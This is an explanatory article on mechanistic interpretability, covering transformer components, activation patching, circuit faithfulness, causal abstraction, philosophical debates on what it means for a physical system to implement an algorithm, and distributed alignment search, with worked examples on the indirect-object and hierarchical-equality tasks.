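# Whether mechanistic interpretability can establish algorithmic explanations of language model behaviour

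## What full access to a network gives, and what it leaves open

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by working out what they compute internally. Most recent work studies language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Training, rather than a programmer, produces the procedures these models follow, by adjusting billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good. Any method a model has for adding two numbers, or for keeping track of who did what, is therefore somewhere in those weights. Researchers hope to recover such methods as algorithms, meaning step-by-step procedures that a person can state and follow, but they disagree about whether their evidence can show that a model runs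 one particular algorithm rather than another.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask how much work would remain in explaining thought and behaviour if researchers could record every neuron in a brain as finely as they liked, during any task, and change that activity with unlimited precision. They cite a long line of philosophers and scientists who thought a great deal would remain, from Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor in the 1970s to Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor in 2017.

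The scenario is unrealistic for brains but close to ordinary working conditions for artificial networks. Anyone who holds a network's weights can read every internal number, overwrite any of them and run the network again, limited only by computing power. As *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out, the companies behind many leading systems do not release the weights, so outsiders do much of their work on open models such as GPT-2 small, an early and modest model from OpenAI. The companies' own researchers do have the access described in the thought experiment, and they face the same question about what to do with it.

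### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model first turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP block, and each component adds its output to the vector that is already there. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

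$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream entering the layer and $h_\ell$ is the stream leaving it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

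Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give every position it can draw on, then copies over a weighted mixture of information from those positions. Researchers say the head "attends to" the positions that get the most weight. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each, or 144 in all.

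Each component of a transformer adds its output to a common total, the residual stream, so a researcher can split the stream into the contributions of individual heads and blocks. This makes transformers fairly convenient to study, but the split doesn't show what the contributions mean. Barez and colleagues describe how single neurons in these networks often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Much research therefore now looks for meaningful directions in the space of activations, spread over many neurons, instead of expecting each neuron to represent one concept.

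### Interventions, circuits and faithfulness

An activation is any number or vector that the network computes on the way to its output. An intervention sets some activations to chosen values and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. Most of the evidence in the field comes from two kinds of intervention, and a task that recurs throughout the literature shows how they work.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right completion is "Mary". In this task, which they call indirect object identification, the sentence names two people and the model has to name the one who receives something from the other. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave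 the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The gap between the two logits averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

Researchers can test which heads matter by ablation, which means removing a head's contribution and measuring how much that gap shrinks. The crudest form sets the head's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a baseline. They instead replaced the output with its mean over sentences with three unrelated names, where no name occurs twice and no single completion is correct. If a head always outputs some name, this replacement preserves that general property but removes the information about which name. Two researchers who ablate the same head with different replacement values may therefore be testing different things.

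An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, takes the replacement from a run on another specific input. Suppose the second sentence reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer is "John". The researcher records a head's activation on this sentence, inserts it into the run on the original one, and checks whether the model's preference moves from "Mary" towards "John". Barez and colleagues define the effect of patching a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ as

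$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ is a measure of performance such as the gap between the two logits, and $\tilde h_S$ stands for the inserted activations. A large value means that the output depends on what those components carry, at least for this input and this replacement.

With enough such measurements, a researcher can propose a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that produces the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed one with 26 attention heads. Researchers usually test a circuit for faithfulness by switching off everything outside it and measuring how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's results. Wang and colleagues added two criteria, completeness (the circuit includes every part that the model uses for the task) and minimality (it includes nothing irrelevant). Barez and colleagues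 report another common usage, in which a faithful circuit must be necessary (removing it damages the behaviour) and sufficient (it produces the behaviour alone). They also say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

Even a circuit with a perfect score is still only a set of matrices, smaller than the original network's, and someone has to explain what those matrices compute.

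### Three levels of description

The gap between a piece of machinery and an account of what it computes is an old concern in cognitive science. Cognitive scientists usually describe it using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in his 1982 book *Vision*. The computational level describes the problem an information-processing system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level describes how physical parts carry out those steps. Ku and colleagues repeat one of Marr's examples, the cash register. It computes addition, which explains why the order in which a shopper's items go through doesn't affect the total. But knowing this doesn't tell us whether the machine adds decimal digits and carries or works in binary, and either procedure could run on gears or on a chip. When Ku and colleagues apply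 the scheme to language models, they take the implementation level to be the network's weights and units, not the processors it runs on.

A second recurring task, hierarchical equality, shows why the middle level needs evidence of its own. The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of it in 1983, and researchers have used it since to test abstract thinking in infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being same or different. Two diamonds followed by two circles call for "yes". So do a diamond and a circle followed by a star and a square, since each pair consists of unlike things. Two diamonds followed by a star and a square call for "no". Psychologists have a natural hypothesis about how to do this, which Geiger and colleagues write as a small circuit with three comparisons:

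$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2]$$

The four objects are $A_1$ to $A_4$, and $C$ is the answer. A square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 if not.

Suppose there are only two shapes, circle and square. A different algorithm compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, instead of comparing the members of each pair, and then checks whether the two results agree. It gives the same answer as the original on all sixteen possible inputs, because with two shapes both algorithms in effect check whether the number of squares is even. A subject with a perfect score could therefore be using either. With more shapes, the two algorithms sometimes give different answers. For two diamonds followed by a star and a square, the crosswise method answers "yes" and the original answers "no". Behaviour can therefore sometimes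 decide between algorithms if the experimenter chooses the inputs well. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make this point against researchers who treat behavioural tests as inferior evidence, arguing that patterns of error and odd behaviour in edge cases can indicate a particular algorithm.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, observe that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. They and many philosophers favour the view that explaining an outcome means identifying what made a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A complete listing of the weights is enough to answer any single question of this kind. Anyone who wants to know what the network would have done with a given activation doubled can double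 it and run the network. But a human reader cannot tell from the listing whether anything in the network corresponds to "the first pair match", and without some such description cannot say whether the network compares the objects pairwise or crosswise. The listing is a causal account at the lowest level, and an algorithmic account has to leave most of it out. *Mechanistic?* (2024), an essay on the meaning of the field's name, argues on general grounds that explanation requires distillation, because a complete explanation of a complex causal system would be burdensome and even counterproductive.

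Distillation involves choices, and researchers disagree about who should make them and how. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, and would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control for a given purpose. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Researchers also disagree about which of Marr's levels the work belongs to. Ku and colleagues place the study of circuits and activation patching at the implementation level, next to brain recording, and would infer algorithms largely from behaviour, as cognitive psychologists do. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) holds that recent methods do reach the algorithms of trained models, and calls this part of the work "algorithmic interpretation". Both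 sides can accept that a patching experiment measures something about weights and activations, but a further argument is needed to conclude from it that the model follows a certain algorithm.

### Three claims about an algorithm

A sentence such as "GPT-2 small finds the indirect object by discarding the repeated name" could mean any of three things, and there can be good evidence for one but none for the next.

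The claim that a model implements an algorithm may mean only that the two give the same outputs. Wang and colleagues offer two descriptions of their task that agree on every sentence from their templates. One is to pick the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The other is to list the names, remove any that occur twice, and output what is left. They differ on "When Mary and John went to the store and John sat down, Mary gave a drink to", where the first gives "John" and the second removes both names. So a 99.3% success rate on the original sentences is not evidence for one description over the other.

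On a stronger reading, the algorithm's intermediate results, such as "John occurs twice", are present in particular activations. Researchers often test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the intermediate result from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it, as Barez and colleagues stress. A transformer carries a great deal of information about its input from layer to layer, and much of it may be irrelevant to the answer.

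Most people take an algorithmic explanation to mean that the model answers as it does *because* it carries out these steps. This requires the intermediate results to affect the answer as the algorithm specifies, which researchers can test with an interchange intervention. Take hierarchical equality with circles and squares again, and suppose that a researcher believes certain activations record whether the first pair match. The network answers "yes" when given four circles. The researcher then runs it on circle, square, circle, square, where the answer is also "yes" because both pairs differ, and transplants the suspected activations from this run into the run on four circles. If they record whether the first pair match, the network now represents the first pair as different and the second as the same, so it should answer "no", even though it answers "yes" to both original inputs. If they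 instead record whether the first and third objects match, the answer should stay the same, since those two are circles in both runs. The experiment can therefore distinguish two algorithms that no behavioural test on circles and squares could.

That improves on matching outputs, but it requires direct access to the internals and rests on assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists three that are common in activation patching: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that patching does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally inactive, and that the measure of behaviour reflects the causal property being studied. Any of these can fail. If a network has two pathways that can each produce the right answer, blocking one changes little, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it does nothing.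 An inserted activation might also push the network into a state that it never enters on ordinary text. The result would then show what the network can do under intervention, but not necessarily what it does normally.

### Two research strategies

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation into a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (the parts of the network that carry it out). It sorts the field's methods for finding an algorithm to test by which of the two researchers look for first.

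In the "where-then-what" strategy, the researcher first looks for a circuit. A real model has too many possible circuits to try them all, so search methods estimate the importance of components or connections one at a time and keep the ones that matter. The usual measure of success is circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs. The researcher then interprets the circuit, for example by looking at which inputs activate a component most strongly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also treats finding a circuit and interpreting it as separate phases. Interpretation has much looser rules. A computer can calculate circuit error on its own, but deciding that a group of heads "removes duplicates" has generally required both data analysis and human judgement.

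The "what-then-where" strategy works in the opposite order. The researcher writes down a candidate algorithm, with its intermediate variables, then searches the activations for places that behave like those variables under intervention. The criterion is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so current methods search for suitable directions using gradient descent, the numerical optimisation method that trains networks. The formal definition of causal abstraction specifies what counts as a match between algorithm and network. Because the strategy starts from an algorithm, it never leaves the algorithm vague, but it can only confirm or reject algorithms that somebody has proposed. Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for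 choosing the candidates. In earlier work on language models, researchers picked a handful by hand.

Hierarchical equality suits the second approach because psychologists had a candidate algorithm before anyone looked inside a network. The work on indirect objects nominally takes the first approach, since Wang and colleagues started from the model's output and traced the important heads backwards, step by step. But they had chosen the task partly because it can be solved by an algorithm that people can understand, and the three main classes of head they describe match that algorithm's three steps.

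## What it takes for a network to implement an algorithm

Before transplanting activations between two runs of a network, a researcher must decide which activations correspond to the variable "the first pair match". If any mapping from activations to variables were acceptable, the experiment would show little, because a clever enough mapping might make any algorithm fit. Philosophers ran into this problem decades ago, when they asked what makes a physical object a computer.

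One early answer is the simple mapping account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces to papers by Hilary Putnam from the 1960s. On this account, an object runs a program if its physical states can be mapped to the program's states so that whenever the program would go from state A to state B, the object goes from a state mapped to A to a state mapped to B. The account does not restrict which mappings can be used.

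### Rocks and walls

In 1988 Putnam himself argued that every object satisfies this kind of definition. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument using a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B, so that over seven steps it goes through ABABABA. A rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07 is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. Let $s_1$ be the states it passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ those in the second, and so on up to $s_7$. If state $a$ is defined as "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" and state $b$ as "$s_2$ or $s_4$ or $s_6$", the rock goes through $abababa$, as the machine requires. The same construction works for any object and any finite automaton (a machine with a fixed, finite set of states) that takes no input. Shagrir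 points out that, for theories of mind, this means a rock and a human being would have the same functional organisation.

Putnam's result for automata with inputs and outputs is more modest but more relevant to neural networks. A rock does not take in questions and give answers, so it can't implement such an automaton. But Putnam argued that any system that does have inputs and outputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. If he was right, the claim that a model produces its answers by carrying out an algorithm's steps would mean only that it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

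John Searle made a similar claim with less detail in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), and repeated it in 1992. He said the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same structure as the program. Searle thought a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection was that being a symbol or a program state is not a physical property like mass. On his view, a voltage or a molecule counts as a 1 only if someone treats it that way, so nobody could discover a computation in the brain the way biologists discovered photosynthesis in leaves.

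### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock matches the machine on only one occasion, whereas a program also specifies what would happen if things went differently. To implement the alternating machine, the rock would have to move to state $b$ if it were in state $a$, however it got there. It doesn't meet this condition, because slightly different weather would have sent it into some other state. Many programs also have states that a particular run never reaches, and Putnam's construction doesn't match those states to anything in the rock.

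These demands are easy to meet. Consider an object with a clock, a part that reliably runs through a long sequence of states, and a dial, a part that stays wherever it is set. Each dial setting gives a new sequence of states, which we can assign to parts of the program that the actual run missed. Chalmers shows that such an object implements every automaton without inputs, counterfactuals included. For automata with inputs, a complete record of the inputs received can replace the clock. Each history of inputs then leaves the object in a different state, which we can label with the state the automaton would reach after the same history. Absurdly, a device that always outputs 0, but has a dial and keeps such a record, then counts as implementing an automaton that tests whether each number is prime and outputs 0 either way.

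Chalmers concludes that the problem comes from treating each state as a single undivided item, when real computations have parts that affect one another. He therefore describes a program's state as a list of components, each with its own rule for how it changes, and requires each component to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The rules must hold for every combination of component values, including combinations that never occur. Under these requirements, the record-keeping trick fails in any realistic system, because every part would have to store the history of every other part. A three-part system would triple in size at each step and be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times larger after a hundred steps. Chalmers would like to exclude even hypothetical systems that large, perhaps by requiring one uniform causal mechanism behind each rule, but he leaves the details open.

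He also replies to Searle that whether an object implements a given program is an objective matter, even though it may implement several at once and an observer may choose which of them to talk about. More recent proposals restrict the mapping in other ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson and Piccinini suggested in 2024 that a physical state should reveal no more about the course of the computation than the computational state it stands for. Mapping a warming rock's successive temperatures to 0, 1, 0, 1 violates this condition, because the temperature also shows how far along the sequence the rock is.

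Chalmers's requirement that each component occupy a separate region is hard to apply to trained neural networks, because their variables usually share neurons. Chalmers himself had doubts about the requirement, since an ordinary computer with virtual memory moves a variable's value from place to place. But he argued that some independence condition is necessary. If an arbitrary function of the whole system's state could determine each component's value, he wrote, the extra structure would disappear and the account would be as permissive as before. Researchers therefore need a condition that is less strict than requiring separate regions but stricter than allowing arbitrary functions.

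### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction uses causal models in place of physical states. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that computes it from other variables. The pairwise algorithm for hierarchical equality is a causal model with seven variables: the four objects $A_1$ to $A_4$, the comparisons $B_1$ and $B_2$, and the answer $C$. A neural network is also a causal model, with a variable for each neuron. Running a model means setting its inputs and computing the other variables in order. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant.

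Let $L$ be the network (the low-level model) and $H$ the algorithm (the high-level model). Write $L_i$ for the network after an intervention $i$, and $\mathrm{Run}(L_i)$ for the complete list of values that results. A comparison between them needs two maps. One, $\tau$, turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. The other, $\omega$, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

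$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the outcome into the algorithm's terms. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention and performs it on the algorithm. The two routes have to arrive at the same place. Supplying an input also counts as an intervention, so the condition includes agreement on ordinary behaviour. It also includes Chalmers's counterfactuals, now in the form of experiments that someone could run.

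The equation puts few limits on $\tau$. A stricter relation, constructive abstraction, builds $\tau$ from separate functions, one for each variable of the algorithm. The function $\pi_X$ reads the value of variable $X$ off its own group of neurons, $\Pi_X$. The groups cannot overlap, and any leftover neurons play no part in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that every simplification of this kind amounts to dropping some variables, merging others and merging some of their values. They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo to show why merging values can improve an explanation. If a bird pecks at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

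### A network small enough to check by hand

In their essay on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues give a network of thirteen neurons that implements the pairwise algorithm in this strict sense. Code a circle as 0 and a square as 1, and let $X_1$ to $X_4$ be the four inputs. The network uses the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(n) = \max(0, n)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Its first hidden layer takes differences within each pair:

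$$H_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(X_1 - X_2), \quad H_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(X_2 - X_1), \quad H_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(X_3 - X_4), \quad H_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(X_4 - X_3)$$

At most one of $H_1$ and $H_2$ is above zero, so their sum is the size of the difference between the first two inputs. Call that sum $p$, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair $q$. The next layer computes

$$K_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q), \quad K_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(q - p), \quad K_3 = p, \quad K_4 = q$$

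and the output neuron combines these with weights $1, 1, -0.99, -0.99$:

$$Y = \mathrm{ReLU}(K_1 + K_2 - 0.99K_3 - 0.99K_4) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99(p + q)\big)$$

The network's answer is "yes" if $Y$ is 0 and "no" if $Y$ is above 0. With two shapes there are four cases.

| First pair | Second pair | $p$ | $q$ | Sum before the last ReLU | $Y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
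| different | same | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 | 0.01 | no |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 | 0 | yes |

The example depends on the minus signs. With +0.99 in place of −0.99, the bottom row would give $Y = 1.98$ and the wrong answer.

To match the algorithm to the network, let each $A_i$ correspond to $X_i$, and $C$ to whether $Y$ is 0. $B_1$ corresponds to the group $\{H_1, H_2\}$, read as 1 if the two activations are equal and 0 if not. $B_2$ corresponds to $\{H_3, H_4\}$, read the same way. The $K$ neurons are not assigned to any variable.

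In the earlier transplant experiment, all the hidden activations are 0 on four circles, and the first hidden layer is $(0, 1, 0, 1)$ on circle, square, circle, square. Transplanting $H_1$ and $H_2$ from the second run into the first changes the first hidden layer to $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, so $p = 1$, $q = 0$ and $Y = 0.01$, and the answer changes to "no". The algorithm predicts this change, because the transplant sets $B_1$ to 0 and leaves $B_2$ at 1.

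The crosswise algorithm gives the same answers but has no counterpart in this hidden layer. Four circles produce the hidden activations $(0, 0, 0, 0)$, and so do two squares followed by two circles. The first and third objects match in the first case but not in the second, so the hidden activations do not determine whether they match. In this strict sense, the network implements only one of the two algorithms, although Putnam's argument implied that it must implement both.

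Even in this small network, the correspondence can fail when a researcher sets activations to values that no input produces. Suppose $H_1$ and $H_2$ are both set to 1. The two activations are equal, so by the rule above the first pair match. But the network adds them to get $p = 2$ and treats the pair as different. If the second pair do match, $Y = 0.02$ and the network's answer is "no", whereas the algorithm's answer is "yes". The correspondence therefore holds only if the rule does not cover such values. Geiger and colleagues accordingly define it, for interchange interventions, only on values that some input produces. Their larger version of the network allows three shapes and uses two input neurons for each object, so there are 81 possible inputs. There are 6,561 ways to choose one input to receive a transplant and one to supply it, and 531,441 ways if each comparison comes from a separate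 run. Their code confirms that the network and algorithm agree in every case.

### Changing the coordinates

Algorithms are harder to identify in trained networks. Geiger and colleagues examined the weights of a network trained on hierarchical equality and gained no insight into whether it used the pairwise algorithm. No grouping of whole neurons had worked in earlier experiments on this task either. The remedy is to describe the activations in different coordinates before grouping them.

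A small example from *Causal Abstraction* shows how this works. Two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are each 0 or 1, and the network has to say whether both are 1. It stores them in two neurons, but rotated by 20 degrees:

$$Y_1 = 0.94X_1 + 0.34X_2, \qquad Y_2 = -0.34X_1 + 0.94X_2$$

Neither neuron holds either input by itself. If both inputs are 1, the neurons hold about 1.28 and 0.60. Suppose a researcher wants to change the stored value of $X_1$ to 0 and, thinking that $Y_1$ holds it, copies $Y_1$ from a run on the inputs 0 and 1. The neurons now hold 0.34 and 0.60, which correspond to inputs of about 0.12 and 0.68, neither of which is possible. The correct procedure is to rotate the pair back by 20 degrees, set the coordinate for $X_1$ to 0, and rotate forward again. This gives 0.34 and 0.94, the values the network computes for the inputs 0 and 1.

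The rotation is reversible, so the new description contains the same causal facts as the old one. In general, a translation is any reversible function from a model's complete states to a new set of variables. The translation and the grouping together make up the alignment map, which specifies what in the activations corresponds to each variable of the algorithm. Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network, where the translation comes from a suitable class. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations the class includes. This definition replaces the separate regions that Chalmers required with separate coordinates, and a free enough choice of coordinates is the kind of arbitrary global function he warned about.

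Geiger and colleagues make the danger plain with a second circuit for hierarchical equality, which could be called the shortcut circuit. It has two internal variables:

$$D_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad D_2 = \big[[A_1 = A_2] = [A_3 = A_4]\big], \qquad C = D_2$$

$D_2$ computes the whole answer in one step from the four objects, and $C$ copies it. No variable compares the second pair. $D_1$ compares the first pair, but nothing else in the circuit uses the result. Overwriting $D_1$ alone never changes the answer, so a standard patching experiment would find that $D_1$ doesn't matter.

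Yet the shortcut circuit counts as implementing the pairwise algorithm if the class of translations is wide enough. Let $B_1$ be $D_1$, and let $B_2$ be $[D_1 = D_2]$. This relabelling is reversible, and it gives $B_2$ the right value on every input. It also gives the right results under intervention. To force $B_1$ to 1, one sets $D_1$ to 1 and replaces $D_2$'s function with one that checks only whether the third and fourth objects match. The circuit then gives the same answer as the pairwise algorithm with $B_1$ held at 1.

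It even passes the transplant test. On four circles, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both 1, so $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 1. On circle, square, circle, square, $D_1$ is 0 and $D_2$ is 1, so $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 0. Transplanting only $B_1$ from the second input into the first should give $B_1 = 0$ and $B_2 = 1$. In the circuit's own variables, this means setting $D_1$ and $D_2$ to 0, which switches the answer to "no", as the algorithm predicts.

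There is a principled case for counting this as implementation. If causal explanation is about what would happen under intervention, the relabelling is enough, because a researcher can use it to answer every what-if question about the algorithm correctly and to change one comparison while keeping the other fixed. Geiger and colleagues accept it for these reasons as implementation in a minimal sense. Many people still feel that the shortcut circuit does something else, which Geiger and colleagues attribute to a further demand that a good explanation also hold for new inputs and further learning.

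But the transplant succeeds because of a computation that the researcher performs while applying the map. Converting the target values back into the circuit's variables requires setting $D_2$ to $[B_1 = B_2]$, which is the last step of the pairwise algorithm. The circuit only copies the result to the output. In the ReLU network, by contrast, the researcher copies over two activations and the network does the remaining computation. An experiment with a complicated alignment map may therefore be measuring computation that the map contributes.

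Allowing only linear maps would exclude this relabelling, because whether two binary digits are equal is not a linear function of them. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the maps are unrestricted, nearly any algorithm that gives the right answers counts as implemented. Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues in *Computation in Context* that even then a claim of implementation can be substantial, if it is understood relative to a particular way of regarding the system that the context supplies. For a network, that would mean naming the permitted maps along with the algorithm.

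### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search, the best-known method for finding an alignment map in a trained network, allows only rotations (strictly, orthogonal matrices, which also include reflections). The researcher chooses an algorithm, a hidden layer, and the number of dimensions $k$ to assign to one of the algorithm's variables. The method then searches for a rotation $Q$ of the layer's activations such that $k$ of the new coordinates behave like that variable.

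Take two inputs, a base $b$ that receives the transplant and a source $s$ that supplies it, with hidden vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$. If $Q_k$ is the matrix whose columns are the $k$ chosen directions, the transplant produces the vector

$$h' = h_b + Q_k Q_k^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

$h'$ matches the source along the chosen directions and the base in every other direction. The network computes an output from $h'$, and the researcher works out what the algorithm would output on the base input with the variable's value taken from the source. Gradient descent adjusts $Q$ to reduce the difference between the two outputs over many pairs of inputs, while the network's weights stay fixed. The search succeeded for the network trained on hierarchical equality, where aligning variables with whole neurons had failed. After a rotation of the hidden layer, the pairwise algorithm was a causal abstraction of the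 network.

Researchers report success as interchange-intervention accuracy. For a set of $N$ transplants, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\text{output of } L_i = \text{output of } H_{\omega(i)}\big]$$

If base and source are always the same input, nothing changes in the transplant and the score reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

The score should be compared with a baseline, because even activations with no influence on the answer can score 50%. Suppose that a researcher picks such activations in a network that always answers correctly. Transplanting them never changes the answer. With two equally common shapes, the first pairs in the source and the base are both "same" or both "different" half the time. In those cases the algorithm also predicts no change, so the activations score 50%. In the shortcut circuit, $D_1$ taken by itself as $B_1$ would score 50%,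 and the same circuit with the relabelling would score 100%.

The score is also weaker than the exact condition it comes from, because it checks only the final output, while the exact condition applies to every variable of the algorithm. The score is also an average, so 95% might reflect rare, scattered failures or consistent failure on one kind of input. Geiger and colleagues mention an alternative by Beckers and colleagues that takes the largest discrepancy over all interventions, so success on many easy cases cannot hide a large failure.

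Interchange-intervention accuracy is still a more demanding test than circuit faithfulness. When *Causal Abstraction* expresses circuit tests in the same framework, the "algorithm" has only three variables: the input, a switch that records whether the connections outside the circuit have been cut, and the output. None of these is an intermediate step. Ablation is similarly limited, because it can show that a network uses a concept but not how.

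One argument for allowing only linear maps is that later layers begin by multiplying activations by a matrix, so they can easily pick up whatever lies along a direction. Much work on language models assumes that variables are encoded linearly, including work on arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall, and Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that had turned out to be non-linear. But there are counterexamples in smaller networks. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. Some of these networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, so a single line in activation space held that symbol for several positions at once, and no rotation could separate the positions. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would conclude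 that the network had no variable for each position, even though it could reproduce the sequence.

### Representation and error

Saying that a network implements the pairwise algorithm usually implies that something inside it represents "these two are the same". Geiger and colleagues take three criteria for this from earlier work by their co-author Jacqueline Harding. An internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state could misrepresent the property.

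In the pairwise algorithm, $B_2$ meets all three conditions. It is 1 exactly when the third and fourth objects match, and the answer depends on it. If someone sets it to 0 when the objects match, it misrepresents them and the final answer is wrong as a result. In the ReLU network, the activations $H_3$ and $H_4$ together play this role. In the shortcut circuit, $D_1$ carries perfect information about the first pair, which a probe would detect, but the circuit doesn't use it. To find anything in that circuit that does represent the first comparison, Geiger and colleagues have to look beyond sets of activations to the whole operation that would force the comparison to a given value. An operation is a strange thing to call a representation, which is another reason to doubt the relabelling.

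Misrepresentation is a problem even for well-behaved networks, because real networks almost never match an algorithm perfectly. Suppose that a network agrees with the pairwise algorithm except on one pair of unlike objects, which it treats as alike. Its wrong answer on that pair can be explained in two ways. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents the pair and therefore answers wrongly. The other explanation is that the network perfectly implements a different algorithm, identical to the pairwise one except that it includes this exception, and strictly speaking does not implement the pairwise one. On this second reading, the network made no mistake and the researcher chose the wrong algorithm.

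The ReLU network illustrates the choice. Its inputs need not be limited to 0 and 1, so suppose three shapes have the codes 0, 1 and 200. Let the first pair be 0 and 200, and the second 0 and 1. Both pairs are unlike, so the correct answer is "yes". But $p = 200$ and $q = 1$, so $Y = \mathrm{ReLU}(199 - 198.99) = 0.01$, and the network outputs "no". The network could be described as checking each pair for sameness but failing to detect a small difference. Or it could be described as never checking for sameness, and instead measuring the gap within each pair and outputting "no" exactly when one gap is more than 199 times the other. The gap description is correct for all numerical inputs. When the inputs are only 0 and 1, no behavioural test or interchange intervention can distinguish it from the pairwise algorithm.

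Geiger and colleagues consider some reasons to prefer the less accurate description. The exception-free algorithm is simpler, and habitually attributing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. The network may also belong to a larger system that treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it, so that the system moves towards the simple algorithm. Both reasons depend on facts outside the original experiment. The thirteen-neuron network has fixed weights and nothing to correct it, so only simplicity could favour the pairwise description. Even then, the description based on gaps would give better predictions to anyone who later used codes as far apart as 1 and 200.

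## A proof that unrestricted mappings make almost any algorithm fit

Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which alignment maps researchers allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if a map only has to be reversible and treat each layer separately, then, under five assumptions, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm that solves it. Putnam had drawn a similar conclusion about automata, but the new proof applies to a definition that includes counterfactuals.

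### The theorem and its assumptions

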